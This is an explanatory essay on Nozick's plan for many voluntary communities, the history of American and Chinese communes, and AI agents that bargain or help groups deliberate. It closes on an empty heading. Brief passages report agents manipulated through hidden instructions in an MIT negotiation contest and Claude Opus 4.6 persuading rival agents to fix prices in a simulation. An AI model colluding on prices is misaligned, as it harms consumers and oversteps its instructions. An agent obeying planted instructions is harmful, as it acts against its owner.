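Israel protected the kibbutzim and mostly let them run their own affairs. The American philosopher Robert Nozick wanted a state that would do this for every kind of community. His book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) ends with a plan for a society of many communities, each with its own rules, whose members are free to leave. Writers on life after transformative AI have taken up the idea, partly because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how best to live.

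Nobody has tried the whole plan, but communes in nineteenth-century America, which members could leave, came fairly close. In 1958 China's government put nearly all rural families into communes they could not leave. A famine followed that killed around 30 million people, and economists still disagree about how much the loss of the right to leave contributed to it.

### Nozick's many utopias

Nozick names Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Hugh Hefner, among many others, and doubts that any one way of life would be best for all of them. According to the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), this is why Nozick thought no single society could achieve every social good at once.

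The plan grows out of a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, including its inhabitants, but each of them can do the same and move out. People stop moving once nobody can imagine a lasting world they would rather live in. Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out two big assumptions, that people lose nothing by leaving a world and that creating one takes no resources.

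Nozick argues that nobody could exploit anyone in a world where people can freely leave one community for another. Suppose Ann's presence is worth 50 a year to the other members of her community. If she took 60, they would be better off without her. If they gave her only 20, another community could offer her 30 and still gain. Competition therefore pushes her share towards 50. That is good for people whose presence others value, but if machines did all the work, Ann could offer a community little except her company.

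Real communities are hard to found and to leave, so Nozick's practical version needs a central authority to stop them from attacking one another or holding members against their will. Within those limits, a community could ban private property, alcohol or divorce because its members would have joined voluntarily. Nozick thinks a national government has no right to impose such bans. He left some hard questions open, including whether people who leave owe the community anything and how children would find out what life is like elsewhere.

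### Who would keep the exits open?

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, writes that Nozick's idea is arguably the nearest thing to a consensus among researchers who think about good futures with advanced AI. The article describes two main ways it could go wrong. If borders are too open, one culture may spread until it replaces all the others. If they are too closed, each community becomes a trap. AI could screen every message from outside, and a government might eventually be able to design new members who have the right to leave but never want to.

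*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* treats the right to leave as the main way to enforce this kind of pluralism, because rulers find it harder to mistreat people who can go. But something has to enforce that right. Courts, treaties or constitutions could do so only if they could overrule the most powerful community, and nobody could leave the jurisdiction of a body with that power. According to the survey, this problem is probably not fatal, since states already play this role, but enforcement would probably be harder when some communities have far more powerful AI than others.

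The political theorist Chandran Kukathas made a similar objection to Nozick without mentioning AI. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas argues that a state protecting the right to leave must decide how easy leaving should be. For example, it might have to rule on whether a commune must return a member's property or let a fifteen-year-old leave. It would also have to collect taxes, which could ruin communities with little to spare. Kukathas concludes that the state "will never be merely a framework".

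Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* calls the debate over whether the enforcer must be a monopoly highly speculative and largely a distraction. It seems more important after transformative AI, because an enforcer strong enough to open every community's exits could also close them. (One proposal is to give the job to an AI.)

### New Harmony and Oneida

American communes operated under state and federal governments that mostly ignored them. Members could leave, and they could usually find paid work or cheap land outside.

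Robert Owen, a Welshman who had run a successful cotton mill, founded New Harmony in Indiana in 1825. Bureau of Public Secrets' *Communalism* calls it the first significant attempt at a purely secular community. Owen bought a ready-made town, with farmland and workshops, and invited almost anyone to come. Within months, about 800 people had arrived, few of them skilled farmers or craftsmen. One of Owen's sons later recalled that they included honest idealists, "lazy theorists" and a few crooks.

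Owen was away for much of the first year. In early 1826 the members adopted a constitution that gave everyone an equal claim to what the community produced, whatever work they did. Within weeks they were asking Owen to take charge. They quarrelled about who was working and about who would own the land, which still belonged to Owen, and groups split off to form communities of their own. The experiment was over by mid-1827, and Owen had lost most of his fortune.

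The town's previous owners were the Harmony Society, a German religious sect under George Rapp that expected Jesus to return soon. Thies reports in *The Success of American Communes* that they held property in common apart from household gardens, believed that even married couples should be celibate, and had 1,000 members in 1817. They sold the town to Owen and moved to Pennsylvania, where the society lasted until the early twentieth century, shrinking as its celibate members grew old and died. The buildings and land were therefore good enough for a commune, and the difference between the two communes probably lay in who joined and what they believed.

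Oneida, in New York State, lasted much longer than New Harmony. John Humphrey Noyes founded it in 1848 for Christians who believed people could become free of sin in this life. Its members, about 300 at the peak, shared all their property and grew prosperous by making steel animal traps and silk thread. They also practised "complex marriage", in which every man was the husband of every woman, and met to criticise one another's faults. Members who left could take back the property they had brought, and those who had brought nothing received $100.

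Oneida broke up over succession, marriage and outside pressure rather than shared property. Noyes wanted his son Theodore to succeed him, but Theodore didn't share the community's faith, and members split into factions. Many of the younger ones wanted ordinary marriages. Local clergymen meanwhile campaigned against the community, and in 1879 Noyes fled to Canada to avoid arrest for statutory rape, since complex marriage had included girls in their teens. The members gave up complex marriage that summer. At the start of 1881 they turned the community into a joint-stock company and divided the shares by members' contributions and length of membership.

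Oneida illustrates Kukathas's point, because the outside authorities did more than protect members' right to leave. It also shows why many people would want them to do more, since that right did little to protect a girl who had grown up there and was in no position to leave.

Outside courts also settled what people could take with them. Joshua Nachtrieb worked for the Harmony Society for decades, left with $200 and sued for a share of its wealth. The US Supreme Court ruled against him in 1856. As in a kibbutz, this made leaving expensive for people who had spent their working lives in the community. Where members could take their capital out, one person's departure could end a commune. Charles Lane helped found Fruitlands in Massachusetts in 1843 but left within a year and withdrew his money, and the community dissolved, according to *Utopian Communities* on Encyclopedia.com.

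### Which communes lasted

In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communes from before the Civil War to test the idea that communes last when they bind their members to them. A commune might, for example, ask members to give up alcohol or sex, hand over their property, cut ties with outsiders, or confess their faults in public. The nine communes that lasted at least 25 years generally did more of this than the 21 that did not.

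All nine were religious, so Kanter's study can't easily separate the effect of these practices from that of religion. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) lists other criticisms. For example, Kanter counted a commune as celibate if it had ever been celibate, and a commune that lasts 50 years has more time to try such practices than one that lasts two. The sociologist John Hall reanalysed the data and found that a shared ethnic background was also associated with commitment.

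Larger samples confirm that religious communes lasted longer. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes and found that religious ones were likelier to survive at every stage of their lives. In another study, of 143 communes between 1776 and 1900, Stephan and Stephan found that 63% of the religious ones survived for ten years, against 17% of the secular ones. The gap was much smaller among 454 modern communes that Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed from 1995 to 2000. Converting both results to yearly rates makes them easier to compare:

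| Sample | Religious communes closing each year | Secular communes closing each year |
|---|---|---|
| 143 communes, 1776–1900 | 4.5% | 16% |
| 454 communes, 1995–2000 | 3% | 5% |

The modern communes were sampled from a directory, so the sample probably misses many that failed early. The effect of religion was no longer statistically significant once Bader and colleagues controlled for size, land ownership, age and other features. Their conclusion that religion has no simple, direct effect may go too far, because their estimate still favoured religious communes, with odds of survival about 1.5 times as high, and missing data had cut the sample to 233. Controlling for age may also hide some of the effect, since communes that religion helps to survive will tend to be older.

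Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) counted the sacrifices that 83 American communes required of their members, such as fasting, dressing plainly, or giving up meat, alcohol or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but requiring more made no difference for secular communes.

Demanding rules may work by keeping out people who would join for the free food. Suppose a year outside is worth 40, while a year in the commune is worth 50 to an idler and 80 to a believer. If the rules lower each value in the commune by 20, the idler gets 30 there and leaves, while the believer gets 60 and stays. In a secular commune, where a year may be worth about 50 to hard workers and idlers alike, the same rules would drive away both. Sosis himself argues that believers accept such rules as sacred, whereas secular members ask what use they are.

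If that is right, the rules work partly by selecting who joins. Selection also makes the evidence hard to interpret, because the most committed people may have chosen the strictest communes and might have made any commune last. Many religious communes were also groups of migrants who shared a language and had already suffered together for their faith. Separating these effects would require assigning people to communes at random, which nobody has done. In laboratory games, groups that require sacrifices from their members do attract fewer free-riders.

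Thies's study of 281 communes suggests a less demanding approach. Strong religious belief and commitment helped communes succeed, but so did letting members keep some private property. Most kibbutzim also moved toward allowing private property after their debt crisis.

Even so, many communities would probably fail under Nozick's plan, and their members would need somewhere to go. New Harmony's members went back to the ordinary economy.

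### China's communes and the free canteens

In the early 1950s, Chinese farm families began pooling their land in cooperatives, which they at first had a formal right to leave. In the autumn of 1958 the Communist Party merged about 750,000 cooperatives into some 24,000 people's communes, averaging around 5,000 households. Membership was compulsory. The communes set up canteens where villagers ate for free, at first often as much as they liked. In many places officials collected families' cooking pots and grain stores. By the end of the year, canteens fed most of the rural population.

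China's grain harvest fell 28% in two years, from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 143.5 million in 1960, according to official figures, and barely rose in 1961. Lin (1990) argues in *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961* that the main cause was farmers' loss of the right to withdraw from their collectives.

Farm work is hard to supervise because nobody can easily tell from the harvest who weeded carefully. A collective therefore depends on its members keeping an agreement to work hard, and Lin argues that they will keep it only if they can punish shirkers by leaving the collective.

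For example, if twenty families farm together and split the harvest equally, a family that slacks saves itself effort worth 20 a year but cuts the total harvest by 60, which reduces each family's share by 3.

| Situation | Yearly payoff to a family |
|---|---|
| It farms alone | 100 |
| All 20 families in the collective work hard | 120 |
| It slacks while the other 19 work hard | 137 |
| All 20 families slack | 80 |

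If families can withdraw, a family that slacks gets 137 for one year, then goes back to 100 when the others leave. If all the families work hard, each gets 120 every year, which is better for any family that puts a weight of at least 17/37, or about 0.46, on next year. Without the right to withdraw, Lin treats each family as if it were playing the game only once. Every family slacks because 137 is more than 120, and all of them end up with 80, less than the 100 they could have earned alone.

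### Was losing the right to leave the cause?

Several economists challenged this argument in the *Journal of Comparative Economics* in 1993. One objection was that the game continued after 1958, because the same villagers still worked together the next year. Hard workers who couldn't leave could still punish a slacker by slacking themselves. In the example, this harsher punishment would leave the original slacker with 80 a year instead of 100. The weight needed for cooperation would then fall from 0.46 to 0.30, so on this reasoning cooperation should have become easier.

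Lin's version still seems more realistic in one respect. A hard-working family surrounded by slackers gains by leaving, so its threat to leave is believable. Retaliating by slacking also hurts the other hard workers, and in a commune of 5,000 households nobody could tell who had slacked first. Even if the repeated game could in theory have kept people working, families that could no longer leave lost the guarantee of doing at least as well as they could alone.

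James Kung questioned whether families had really been free to leave before 1958. Officials had put heavy pressure on them to stay in the larger cooperatives that spread in 1956, yet the harvest kept growing for two more years. Lin's explanation also fits the recovery poorly, because the harvest was nearly back to its 1958 level by 1965, although families didn't regain control of their farming until around 1980. Lin replies that the land and labour used in farming remained much less productive until then. That makes losing the right to leave a better explanation for two decades of inefficient farming than for the sudden collapse.

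Li (2011), in *Efficiency of Agriculture Collectivization*, rejects Lin's conclusion and blames the government's control of farm prices and production plans. If the state decides what you grow and pays too little for it, it is rational to work less on it, whether or not you can leave.

Another explanation is that the government took too much out of farming. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, describe the disaster as a failure of central planning, in which leaders expected huge gains from collective farming and moved workers and other resources into industry. In a 2005 version, Li and Yang attribute about a third of the fall in grain output to this diversion, about 28% to taking so much grain from villages that farmers were too hungry to work well, and about 13% to bad weather, which the government blamed for years.

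A smaller harvest doesn't by itself explain who starved. Local officials had reported wildly exaggerated harvests, so the government set high quotas. It took about 29% of the grain in 1958 and 40% in 1959, before selling some back to villages. The harvest fell by 15%, but the grain left after collection fell by 27%. Officials also had reason to keep quiet, because in the summer of 1959 Mao dismissed the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policy, and a campaign against other critics followed.

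Gene Chang and James Wen blame the canteens for the famine. They point out that people were already starving in some places in the winter of 1958–59, soon after the largest harvest China had ever had. A family that eats from its own store has a reason to make the grain last until summer. In a commune of 5,000 households, a family that ate one kilo less saved 0.2 grams for itself. Villagers therefore ate far too much in the autumn, and many canteens ran out within months. This explains the early hunger well, but not why the harvest kept falling in 1960, when nobody was overeating.

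The canteens also gave officials control over food. Some officials punished villagers by refusing them meals, and families without pots or grain could not cook for themselves. In some of the worst areas, militia blocked the roads to stop hungry people from leaving. The villagers had lost the right to leave the commune's farms and, in practice, the village.

### What a person could leave with

American communes mostly harmed their members less than China's did because their members could leave, but the right to leave didn't make the communes last. New Harmony's members could withdraw at any time, as Lin's theory requires, but this did not deter slackers.

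It also worked because Americans could support themselves outside. If machines do nearly all paid work, people who leave a community will need an income that goes with them. Suppose the national dividend is $30,000 a year and a community gives its members a living worth $40,000. If the government pays the dividend to each person, someone who leaves loses $10,000, so the managers can't let life there get much worse without losing people. If it pays the community, someone who leaves loses the full $40,000, and the managers could cut that to almost nothing before anyone would be better off leaving. Nozick's plan therefore seems to need a dividend paid to individuals and a rule that no community can make members sign it away for good.

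The government that paid the dividend would then have the kind of power over a whole country that canteen officials had over a village. Moving to another community would not help people whose payments it had stopped, and they would have to find another country willing to admit them.

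## AI agents that bargain for everyone

Under Nozick's plan, people who can't stand how their neighbours live can move to another community. AI might let them stay and strike a deal instead. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier proposes giving everyone a personal AI agent that learns what its owner wants and bargains with other people's agents over issues such as noise, pollution and new buildings. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

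If your child had asthma, your agent would quote a price for diesel trucks to enter your street, and a delivery company's agent would either pay it or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents would drop their prices and clear the road. A developer who wanted to put up an ugly building would have to offer the homeowners a price they would accept. Krier thinks special interests inevitably capture top-down rules, and this scheme would leave developers no planning office to capture.

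### Why cheap bargaining would help

The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that when people can bargain, the law affects who pays but not what they end up doing. Suppose a bakery's night shift earns it $500 a month but keeps the family next door awake, and the family would pay up to $300 a month for quiet. If the law lets the bakery make noise, the family can't offer enough to stop it, and the shift continues. If the law gives the family a right to quiet, the bakery pays them between $300 and $500 a month, and the shift still continues. If quiet were worth $800 a month to the family, the shift would end under either law.

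But the two sides first have to find each other, agree on terms and check that everyone keeps to them. Economists call the cost of this a transaction cost. If it comes to $250, the bakery and a family with a right to quiet won't make a deal that would gain them only $200 between them. When thousands of people are affected, the costs usually rule out bargaining, and governments impose one rule on everybody. Krier thinks legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies with AI.

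Krier admits that starting rights still matter a lot. A poor farmer who needs cash may sell a rich factory the right to pollute, even if the pollution does more harm than the factory's profits are worth.

The state would therefore keep several jobs. Democratic politics would settle who has which rights, starting from existing law. Courts would make the delivery company pay if it broke its agreement. The government would ban things that no payment could make acceptable, such as creating a pathogen that could start a pandemic. It might also give people vouchers to pay for an agent, much as Sweden does for schools.

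### What a loyal agent would still hide

AI can cut transaction costs, but bargaining also fails because neither side knows how much the other wants the deal. Suppose Ann has a right to quiet evenings and her neighbour Ben wants to hold a party. The quiet is worth between $0 and $100 to Ann, and the party is worth between $0 and $100 to Ben, with every amount equally likely. Each knows only their own figure. Their agents agree to report both figures and, if Ben's is higher, to let him hold the party and pay Ann the amount halfway between the two.

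If the quiet is worth $30 to Ann and her agent reports this honestly, she gains $12.25 on average from dealing with an honest Ben. If her agent says $50, she gains $16.25, because the higher price more than makes up for the deals she loses. An agent that serves Ann well will therefore lie, however little time or effort negotiating takes.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions:

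1. The deal happens whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
2. Each side does best by being honest if the other side is honest.
3. Neither side expects to lose by taking part, so nobody has to be forced.
4. No outsider puts money in.

The theorem assumes that the two valuations are independent, that their ranges overlap, and that every amount in each range is possible. If only a few amounts are possible, a perfect procedure may exist. For example, if the seller values the item at either $1 or $4 and the buyer values it at either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 leads to a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

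As in a second-price auction, Ann and Ben would do best to be honest if neither one's own figure set their price. Ben would then have to pay Ann's figure, and Ann would have to receive Ben's. If Ann's figure is $30 and Ben's is $50, Ben pays $30, Ann gets $50, and somebody has to cover the $20 difference, which is all the deal was worth. Averaged over all possible figures, the subsidy would be $16.67, as much as the whole gain from bargaining.

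Without a subsidy, the best workable rule allows the party only if it is worth at least $25 more to Ben than the quiet is to Ann. A simple game produces this result. Ann and Ben each name a price, and if Ben's is at least as high as Ann's, the party goes ahead and Ben pays Ann the average of the two. In equilibrium, Ann asks for $25 plus two thirds of what the quiet is worth to her, and Ben offers $8.33 plus two thirds of what the party is worth to him. If the quiet is worth $30 to Ann and the party is worth $50 to Ben, she asks for $45 and he offers $41.67, so there is no party, although both would have been happy with $40.

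The first two rows below restate the figures from Crawford (2015), *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, in dollars. The last row adds the simplest alternative, a price that neither side can influence.

| Rule | Chance of a party | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party whenever it is worth more than the quiet | 50% | $16.67 | 100% |
| Party only if it is worth at least $25 more | 28% | $14.06 | 84% |
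| Party only if both accept a fixed price of $50 | 25% | $12.50 | 75% |

Losing 16% of the gain seems tolerable. The loss can be larger when valuations are distributed differently, but Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best workable rule always secures at least half of the possible gain if the valuations are independent.

AI agents might also bargain better than people. Crawford notes that in experiments, many people reason only a step or two ahead. Two traders who each treat the other's offer as random would make a deal only if the gap between their valuations were at least $50, which secures half of the possible gain. Agents that played the equilibrium would raise this to 84%. Krier's proposal therefore works fairly well for two neighbours.

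### When every neighbour can refuse

Private information is a much greater obstacle when a whole group has to agree. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved that when a yes-or-no decision needs everyone's consent, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everybody knows that the project is worthwhile.

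*Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden, 1997) lists the conditions: each person's valuation must be private and independent of the others', participation must be voluntary, the project must pay for itself, and nobody can be excluded from it.

Suppose a developer would gain $70 per resident by building on a street, and each resident would lose between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. On a long street, the average loss is about $50, so the project is almost always worthwhile. The last column shows the highest chance of agreement that any voluntary procedure could achieve.

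| Residents | Chance that the project is worthwhile | Best possible chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 82% | 55% |
| 10 | 99% | 13% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 0.03% |

On a street of 50, one resident's stated loss hardly affects whether the building goes up, so residents may as well claim they would lose $100. Some really would lose about that much, and the developer needs their consent too. Since nobody can tell who is exaggerating, the developer would have to pay everyone about $100 for a project that brings in $70 per resident.

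Krier's answer is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone gets the same payment. A homeowner who exaggerates can then block the deal but can't raise their own payment. This works if the price doesn't depend on what the homeowners enter, but it doesn't ensure that they all agree. If the developer offers everyone $70, each homeowner has a 70% chance of accepting, and the chance that all ten accept is under 3%.

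People's valuations are often correlated, which helps. When scientists found that CFCs (chemicals once common in refrigerators) damaged the ozone layer, many people probably raised their estimates of the harm from CFC plants at the same time. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that a procedure can check each person's answers against everyone else's, and that large groups can reach the efficient outcome. But in the cheapest version, people who suffer a lot from a plant get paid only if everybody reports suffering a lot, so they would usually get nothing while the plant ran.

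Dearden finds that large groups can also do well if they can exclude people who don't pay. Exclusion is possible for toll roads and cable television, but nobody can exclude one house from the street's clean air.

### Hold-outs and free riders

Groups can fail to agree even when everyone's valuation is known. Suppose a railway needs ten plots of land, each worth $100,000 to its owner, and would gain $1.2 million from having all ten. The last owner to sell can demand nearly the whole $200,000 surplus, so every owner wants to be last. An owner who delays selling for this reason is called a hold-out. According to the wiki article *Myerson & Satterthwaite (1983)*, Scott Kominers and Glen Weyl showed in 2012 that private valuations make this worse. No voluntary scheme that pays for itself can guarantee that the plots are assembled efficiently.

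A free rider stays out of a deal that will go ahead anyway. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson modeled this by letting people decide whether to take part before bargaining starts. Those who take part then bargain perfectly, as Coase assumed.

For example, suppose an air filter costs $595 and is worth $10 to each of 100 households. If they all attend, each pays $5.95 and gains $4.05. But a household that stays home gets the full $10 benefit without paying, as long as at least 60 others attend. If every household attends with the same probability, then in the only equilibrium where anyone attends, each does so about 1% of the time, so they almost never buy the filter. *Mechanism Design for the Environment* applies similar reasoning to pollution agreements between communities and concludes that "even a diehard Coasian should agree that outside intervention is needed".

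AI agents might help, because households could program them to sign only if all 100 sign. If any household stayed out, nobody would get the filter. People can write such contracts now, but the threat to go without the filter isn't believable, because if one household refuses, the other 99 still gain by buying it themselves. The threat might be believable if it came from an agent whose code the others could inspect. But a household that doesn't care about the air could then block the filter, and others could pretend not to care to avoid paying. The contract stops free riding by giving every household a veto, which brings back Mailath and Postlewaite's problem.

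### Ways to get an honest answer, and what they cost

Agents could prove their owners' valuations instead of stating them. Ann's and Ben's agents might hand their owners' records to a program that sets a price and then deletes everything. Krier also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. These would work well for facts such as a medical diagnosis, but no document certifies how much Ann likes quiet. An agent that had known her for years could make a good estimate, though she might complain about noise more often if she knew that complaining raised her price.

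Voluntary disclosure can also become hard to refuse. Krier imagines a health insurer's agent studying customers' eating habits and offering discounts. Suppose ten customers will cost an insurer $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, and each pays the average of $5,500. The five cheapest to insure would pay less if they opened their records. The average cost of the rest is then $8,000, so two more open theirs, and eventually only the most expensive customer has not. Each customer then pays their own expected costs, and the insurance no longer protects people known to be ill.

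Forcing people to accept a deal removes the need for disclosure. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier economists had found procedures that get honest answers, are efficient and need no subsidy, but only if people who expect to lose can't refuse. On the developer's street, a majority would almost always vote to accept $70 each, but about three in ten residents would be worse off even after the payment, by $15 on average, and couldn't refuse. Towns already build roads in much this way. But compulsion also brings back an authority that can overrule people. A developer would want to capture that authority, and Krier's proposal was meant to make it less necessary.

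Krier's remedy for people who name absurd prices is a Harberger-style tax, named after the economist Arnold Harberger. Anyone who tries to block a building by claiming their property is worth $10 million has to pay tax on $10 million. In stronger versions, the owner must also sell to anybody who offers the stated price.

Suppose an owner values a plot at $30,000 and expects one buyer, who is equally likely to value it at any amount up to $100,000. Without a tax, the owner's best asking price is $65,000. With a 40% tax on the stated price, it falls to $45,000, much closer to what the plot is worth to them. But at the same tax rate, an owner who values a similar plot at $80,000 would state only $70,000 and might have to sell it for less than it is worth to them. No single rate leads every owner to state their true value. The wiki article cites an estimate by Weyl and Zhang that a tax of this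 kind would raise the value of the economy's assets by 4%, but people who are very attached to their homes would face higher taxes or forced sales.

Krier also wants groups that veto a project to compensate everyone who loses from the veto. Those people would have a reason to exaggerate their losses, so the agents would face the same problem again.

### How AI agents have bargained so far

In 2025, MIT researchers ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at getting a large share of a deal. Some entrants used hidden instructions to manipulate the opposing agent.

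In the same year, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, in which customer agents searched for businesses, compared offers and paid. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the agents could easily find the right businesses, but they did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to take the first offer they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering better quality. This is a serious weakness for Krier's proposal, which needs agents that can weigh thousands of offers, although newer models may be less prone to it.

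In an Anthropic experiment called Project Deal, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In other runs of the same market, some people had a stronger model and others a weaker one. Agents using the stronger model sold items for about $2.70 more and bought them for about $2.45 less, when the average price was around $20. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair.

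A loss of about 12% on every trade would add up quickly if agents handled most of people's buying and selling, and people who don't notice the loss won't switch to a better agent. These experiments tested simple purchases and negotiations between a few parties, but not the hardest part of Krier's proposal, in which a whole street has to agree and anyone can refuse.

### Who would own the agents

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues share much of Krier's optimism. They expect agents to greatly reduce transaction costs and to make better kinds of market practical, such as job matching based on each person's full ranking of thousands of jobs. They also warn that markets become congested when acting in them takes little effort. If an agent can apply for a thousand jobs almost effortlessly, employers get more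 applications than they can handle. They treat the overall effect on people's welfare as an open question.

One worry is that rich people will have better agents. Copying software costs almost nothing, so Shahidi and colleagues expect competition to keep prices down. But if an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price could rise with the amount at stake. Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours and that vouchers could cover the poorest. But Project Deal suggests that differences between models matter, and a basic voucher might buy only a weaker model. A commenter on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute also feared that people with the strongest agents could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforced the rules.

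A platform may also own the agents that people use. Shahidi and colleagues compare these to bowling shoes, which you borrow where you play. Such agents work smoothly on their own platform but may steer users towards whatever profits its owner. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how a broker would maximise its profit if two people could trade only through it. With Ann and Ben, it would allow the party only if the gap were at least $50. The average gain would fall from $14.06 to $8.33, and the broker would keep half of that, leaving Ann and Ben $4.17 between them.

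Krier expects users to abandon disloyal agents because switching would take almost no effort. That is plausible if people can use their own agent on any platform. But some platforms already block outside agents, and a few firms control the computing power and data needed to build the best models. A law that forced platforms to admit outside agents would help, though Shahidi and colleagues warn that large firms could capture the regulator as well.

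AI agents that make bargaining easier also make collusion easier. Krier hopes that 10,000 residents' agents could agree in a nanosecond on one price for accepting a factory's pollution. The agents of five cement companies could agree on a price just as fast. In a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging any messages. In a vending-machine simulation that Andon Labs reported in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to make as much money as possible, persuaded rival agents to fix prices. Regulators might use AI to detect cartels, but they would also have to decide which coalitions counted as unions and which as cartels, and both sides would lobby over that decision.

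The government could do the most damage, because it decides who has which rights to sell. Krier accepts that this leaves a commitment problem, and suggests automated audits and public records to make bribery and theft easier to see. Somebody would still have to punish any breach. If machines did nearly all paid work, a right to clean air or quiet might be one of the few things ordinary people could still sell. A government could wipe out much of the value of a right to quiet by changing the default to a right to make noise. Residents' agents would then be bargaining over how much residents should pay for quiet.

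## AI-assisted deliberation and voting

A large group will rarely agree on a deal if every member can refuse it, so groups that need a decision usually let a majority overrule the rest. Several proposals would use AI to improve such decisions by drafting statements that most people accept, voting on a person's behalf, designing rules for sharing money, or forecasting a policy's effects. Each use depends on people telling the AI what they really think, and on its operators not using it to get their own way.

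### Drafting common ground

Google DeepMind researchers built the best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. Each round took a group of about five people roughly 15 minutes:

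1. Everyone privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicted how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system held a simulated election with the predicted rankings and showed people the leading drafts.
5. People ranked these themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote new versions for a second vote.

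In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member also wrote statements, after some training and with a bonus for each one the group liked best. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer. Groups became less divided after using the AI, but groups whose members only exchanged opinions did not. *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the British population.

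The AI's 56 to 44 win over an amateur mediator is modest, but a human mediator could not read a thousand opinions. A bigger limitation is that the statements had no consequences for participants, so they had no reason to lie. Tessler and colleagues say that users must be prepared to contribute in good faith.

### Why some voters can always gain by lying

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that choosing the right voting rule can't guarantee honest voting. Suppose a rule picks one winner from three or more options, any of which could win, and voters may rank them in any order. Then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or some voter will sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

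For example, ten people are choosing between a pool, a library and a skate park.

- Four prefer the pool, then the library, then the skate park.
- Three prefer the library, then the pool, then the skate park.
- Three prefer the skate park, then the library, then the pool.

They use the Schulze method, a ranked voting system that can also combine the Habermas Machine's rankings. It compares the options in pairs, and an option that beats each of the others wins. If the results form a cycle, then with three options the method ignores the narrowest victory. The four pool supporters can exploit this by falsely ranking the library last.

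| Pair | Everyone is honest | Pool supporters rank the library last |
|---|---|---|
| Library against pool | Library, 6–4 | Library, 6–4 |
| Library against skate park | Library, 7–3 | Skate park, 7–3 |
| Pool against skate park | Pool, 7–3 | Pool, 7–3 |
| Winner | Library | Pool |

The lie is risky because it would have elected the skate park, which the liars like least, if the three library supporters had preferred the skate park to the pool. Liars need to know other voters' preferences to avoid this, so a mediator that keeps opinions private makes lying harder to plan. The mediator can also draft new options, such as a library with a small pool, that leave fewer people with a reason to lie.

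But Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any procedure in which people's actions determine the outcome without a lottery, so it still applies when people write paragraphs instead of casting ballots. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that adds up how strongly people feel may reward exaggeration more than one that uses only rankings. That is a good reason to use rankings, but people can misreport those too, as the pool supporters did when they lied about the order of the other two options.

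AI could also help people work out when misreporting their preferences would benefit them. In simulations reported in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents that knew everyone's preferences gained by misreporting their own under a simple rule for matching people to places, but often left themselves worse off by doing so under a more complicated rule.

Training AI models on people's judgments has the same problem. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that a single dishonest rater can ruin the result of one existing method in the worst case. They also proved that, with k raters, any method that removes the incentive to lie can deliver as little as 1/k of the possible benefit.

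The proposed remedy is to use medians, which requires extra assumptions about the choices available. Suppose five people want tax rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If the group adopts the average, 30%, the last person can raise it to 40% by asking for 100%. If it adopts the median, also 30%, asking for 100% changes nothing. People gain nothing by exaggerating under the median when the options lie on a line and everyone prefers those closer to their favourite, which is often true of tax rates but not of choices about pools and libraries.

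### Attempts to steer the machine

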